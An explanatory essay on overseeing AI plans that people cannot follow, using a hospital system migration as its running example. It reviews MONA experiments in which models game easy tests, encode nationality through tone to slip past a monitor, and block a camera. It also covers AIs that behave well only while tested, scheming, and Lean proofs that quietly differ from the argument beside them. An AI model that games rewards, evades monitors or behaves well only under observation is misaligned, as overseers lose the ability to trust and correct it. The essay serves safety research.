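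The planner also improves, so better criticism might not be enough. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Their own experiment was too small to show which effect will be larger as models grow.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents. Its method aims to keep an agent's rate of misaligned actions close to a level chosen in advance. When small GPT-5.4-mini models oversaw a larger GPT-5.4 agent on software tasks, the rate stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the target, and even one overseer gave usable results. So a weaker overseer can sometimes limit a stronger agent without matching its ability. But the models belonged to the same generation, and the researchers could measure which actions were misaligned, which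 the manager usually can't do until patients are using the new system.

Overseers may also benefit from a limit on what models can do without writing down their reasoning. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, leading models such as GPT-5.5 can answer questions without written reasoning about 50% of the time when those questions take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly once a year, more slowly than METR's. A plan that would take a person days probably still requires written reasoning, which an assistant could search for mentions of children's doses. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove a model's actions.

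Checking may therefore stay easier than planning, as Leike argued, and the length of the plan may matter little if an assistant can direct the manager to one faulty line. But the assistant must judge plans well, and AI systems' judgement may improve more slowly than their ability to produce plans. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

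Reinforcement learning could explain the difference. A planner can practise on thousands of software tasks where each solution either passes its tests or fails, but an assistant judging whether a migration is safe enough for a children's ward has far fewer clear answers to learn from. If this difference persists, the manager's assistant could fall behind the planner even if both are copies of the same model.

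## What can be done with a plan that no one can follow?

If her assistant falls behind the planner, the manager may have to decide on a plan that nobody she trusts can follow. She could reject it and keep the old system, but a hospital that always did this would get little benefit from a very capable planner. Developers could also train planners to write plans that are easier for people to check, though the plans would be somewhat worse. Other methods would let her accept a plan without following it, but each requires her to understand something else, such as the results of a trial or the wording of a proof.

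### Rewarding steps before anyone sees the results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is related to Wei Dai's idea of marking down actions that the overseer can't follow.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action so as to maximise

this step's reward + all the rewards it expects from later steps.

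It can therefore learn to do something early on that makes its later steps score better, such as disabling an alarm. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

this step's immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer bases her approval on how much she estimates the step will help later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because she approves of steps that prepare for later ones, but it learns only preparations that make sense to her. If the hospital's planner discovered that archiving the patients' weights at step 90 would fool a check at step 300, it would get no extra reward for doing so.

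Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on the thorough tests.

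In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. The researchers made up data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example describing the same income and expenses more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, the model ignored nationality and scored about as well as was possible without that information.

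The last environment was a simple grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments to bring out the problem. The two with language models had only two steps each, and no people acted as overseers. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat without extra supervision, but not how well it would work on a plan of 400 steps.

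### The cost of being understood

An AI trained with MONA also doesn't learn good strategies if people can't see why they are good. In one game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who only understood how good it was after the game. An overseer who scored each move in advance would probably have given it a low score. A MONA agent could still outperform people, because recognising a good step is usually easier than thinking of it. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

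MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could have written a program that printed the answers the tests expected. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. MONA would treat a document containing all 400 steps of the hospital's migration as a single step, so the AI would have to propose the migration piece by piece. Even then, steps 90 and 212 could do harm together by accident, and MONA wouldn't help anyone notice, because it only removes the AI's incentive to arrange such a combination.

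The overseer must also ignore what happens after each step. In one version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model complete each application and based their approval on the copy's decision. The model then learned to pass on nationality again. This is a problem for the manager, because the results of a trial may be the best evidence she can get about a plan she doesn't understand.

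### Moving one ward first

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research. A companion report on AI agents lists ten principles for managing them, including human oversight, validated deployment and interruptibility. It describes agents starting under close supervision and earning autonomy by performing well. The hospital could likewise approve the first part of its migration plan, and approve the rest only after that part has worked.

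The manager can't make 400 careful decisions, but she could make four. To choose where to make them, she can ask how much harm a step could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether it exposes sensitive information. In this plan, she might decide separately whether to copy patient records out of the old system, move the first ward, move the other wards, and delete the backups.

Suppose the children's ward switches to the new system first. The old system keeps running too, and a pharmacist compares their doses before a nurse gives any drug. For the two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms, one screen shows 180 milligrams and the other shows 500. The manager stops the migration before anyone is hurt, without knowing which steps caused the mismatch.

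She did need to know what to compare and which ward to try. On a ward for adults, where doctors base fewer doses on weight, the same plan might have passed. The number of patients matters too. The table shows the chance that a trial includes at least one patient affected by a fault, if the fault affects patients at random.

| Patients the fault affects | Trial with 30 patients | Trial with 300 patients |
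|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% |

A successful trial on one ward is therefore good evidence that a plan has no common faults, but it could easily have missed rare ones. The trial also delays the benefits of the new system and takes up staff time. Running two systems side by side creates a risk that two nurses working from different screens will each give the same child the same drug.

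### Harm that a trial can't catch

A trial helps only if the harm appears before the manager has to decide on the rest of the plan. A week-long trial in November wouldn't reveal that the new system will stop warning about dangerous drug combinations after its March catalogue update. The manager could extend the trial past the update, but only if she knew the update mattered. Someone who can't follow a plan may not know how long to wait for its effects. Other faults appear only at full scale. For instance, the network may be able to handle the dispensing cabinets of one ward but not of twenty.

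Irreversible steps are a different problem. If the hospital deletes its backups and later discovers that the new records are wrong, it can't restore the old ones. The manager can reduce this risk by postponing the deletion for a year, but some plans consist mainly of an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. The developer can test the model first but can't recall it after publication, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly.

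A trial could also mislead her if the AI recognised it as a trial and behaved well only until the last ward had moved. Bengio and colleagues list finding tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested as a research priority. Their companion report covers agents that malfunction, are misused or are compromised, but not agents that work as built and pursue the wrong goals.

The manager can safely use the first ward's results to decide about the second. But if the developer also rewards the planner whenever a trial succeeds, the planner can learn to make trials succeed, perhaps by recommending that they be run on an adult ward. That would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

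### Accepting a proof without following it

A person can accept a mathematical result without following its proof if a computer has checked every step. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can do this checking. If the code for a proof compiles with no gaps and no added assumptions, the theorem written in the code is true.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 problems, giving mathematicians many results to check. Many came with Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician could easily spend longer than that reading one manuscript.

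Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

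In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, so somebody still has to follow the argument for the rest. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority that Lean hasn't verified.

### What does the proof prove?

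Even a valid Lean proof may not match the argument written beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the factors to (x + 1)(x − 1)² and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was right.

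Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one place, OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Still, a mathematician who borrows an intermediate result from the paper may be using something that no computer has checked. Similarly, a proof that the hospital's plan works wouldn't show that the AI's reasons for step 212 were true.

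Somebody must also check that the theorem means what people think it means. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Five physicists who had received the 1,147-page manuscript from OpenAI first released only the Lean code and their assessment of it, and published the manuscript later. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem establishes existence only in a weak sense. According to the official statement of the $1 million prize problem, this kind of existence isn't enough by itself. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the physicists' assessments of this part mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims in words. He is a harsh critic of OpenAI, and other experts may value the result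 more highly. But Lean can't settle a disagreement about which theorem would count as a solution.

The manager could be misled in the same way. Suppose the AI proves that, after the migration, every prescription has a dose. This is true even if a two-year-old's dose is 500 milligrams. She needs a proof that every patient's dose of every drug is the same in both systems. She can understand that statement without knowing how the conversion works, and no valid proof of it exists for a plan that includes step 212.

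Most of what she cares about is harder to write down. A proposal called guaranteed safe AI would extend such proofs to AI systems that act in the world. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI will keep to them in the model. Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough model of most situations that matter. The hospital's model would have to include nurses who misread screens and children whose recorded weight is out of date. There is also no agreed formal definition of a "safe enough" migration. If the hospital accepted only fully proved plans, it would have to reject nearly all of them. It could more realistically demand a proof for the dose conversion and judge the rest in other ways.

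### Leaving the judgement to an AI

The manager could instead let an AI decide whether the plan should go ahead. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers this on a much larger scale, where people hand AI almost all the work of building later AI systems, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that people who insist on making every decision themselves will become too slow to compete with those who don't.

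Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, regards deferring to an AI as very risky and would much rather have more time. It says an AI must meet two broad conditions before people defer to it. The AI must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against them. It must also work faithfully and competently on tasks too vague or open-ended for people to check, which includes making sensible judgements where feedback is poor or missing.

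The post recommends deferring first to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires and no more intelligent than the best human experts. Such systems should be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. If they are good enough, they could make their successors more trustworthy than themselves. The post expresses fair confidence that something like this can happen, but less certainty about how hard it is to reach the starting point.

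People can also defer on some tasks and not others. At the hospital, an AI could choose the order in which the wards move, while the pharmacist still sets doses. The manager would then need to know which decisions she had handed to the AI and when to take them back.

### In charge of work she can't follow

*What Success Might Look Like* describes how a person could stay in charge after deferring to AI on nearly everything. Its example is a hypothetical chief executive whose company's AI does research she can't understand. Each night, her AI assistant works out which decisions she has to make and how to explain the research through effects she recognises, such as what it will do to people's lives. AI systems from another company question the assistant about its plans and check its work. A human employee questions it too, though according to the essay he could never catch it in a deliberate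 lie.

The chief executive resembles a customer who can't build a product but can often tell when it doesn't work. Where she can't tell, the AI has to help her divide the problem until she can judge the parts that affect her. According to the essay, this is hard work, and the system would eventually fail if everyone in her position stopped doing it properly. The essay assumes researchers have already solved the technical problem of making such an AI follow instructions, so it describes a goal without giving evidence that anyone can reach it.

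The researcher Max Harms has proposed a kind of AI that might fit this description. This "corrigible" AI would aim only to keep its principal, the person or group in charge of it, able to notice and correct its flaws. If someone asked it for coffee, it would confirm what kind they wanted, check that the cup wouldn't burn them, and then bring it. Its actions should be easy to see, stop and reverse, and a person who took the time should be able to understand them. A corrigible planner ought to tell the manager about the changed doses without being asked, because she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about.

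Harms thinks this aim would be easier to train into an AI than human values, because it is simpler. He also expects small errors in training to do less damage. An AI that learned human values slightly wrong would probably resist correction, but one that was almost corrigible would mostly allow it. Researchers could then remove its remaining faults through slow experiments, starting while they could still out-think it.

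A corrigible AI wouldn't refuse orders on moral grounds. If its principal ordered a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build the weapon. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw of his proposal. He also says an operator could misunderstand a warning and go ahead anyway, as the manager might if she read "some doses will change" and thought it meant a few rounding errors.

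### From the plan to the planner

If the manager defers to an AI, she no longer has to understand the plan, but someone has to understand the AI well enough to know that it deserves her trust. An AI that only pretended to be corrigible could sound as honest as a corrigible one until it no longer needed her approval. Redwood Research's post mostly sets this problem aside by assuming that someone else has dealt with scheming and with other reasons why tests of an AI's behaviour might mislead. If developers use one AI to vouch for another, someone has to understand the AI that does the vouching. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly do this inside their companies, and that people may then struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself.

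But it may be easier to examine one planner thoroughly than to examine all its plans. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 13 hours reading a 400-step plan, that would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Specialists could spend the same time studying the planner, testing it on plans with known faults and looking for signs that it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. They would have to repeat much of this work whenever the developer changed the model. If they missed a fault, it could reach all 1,000 hospitals at once.
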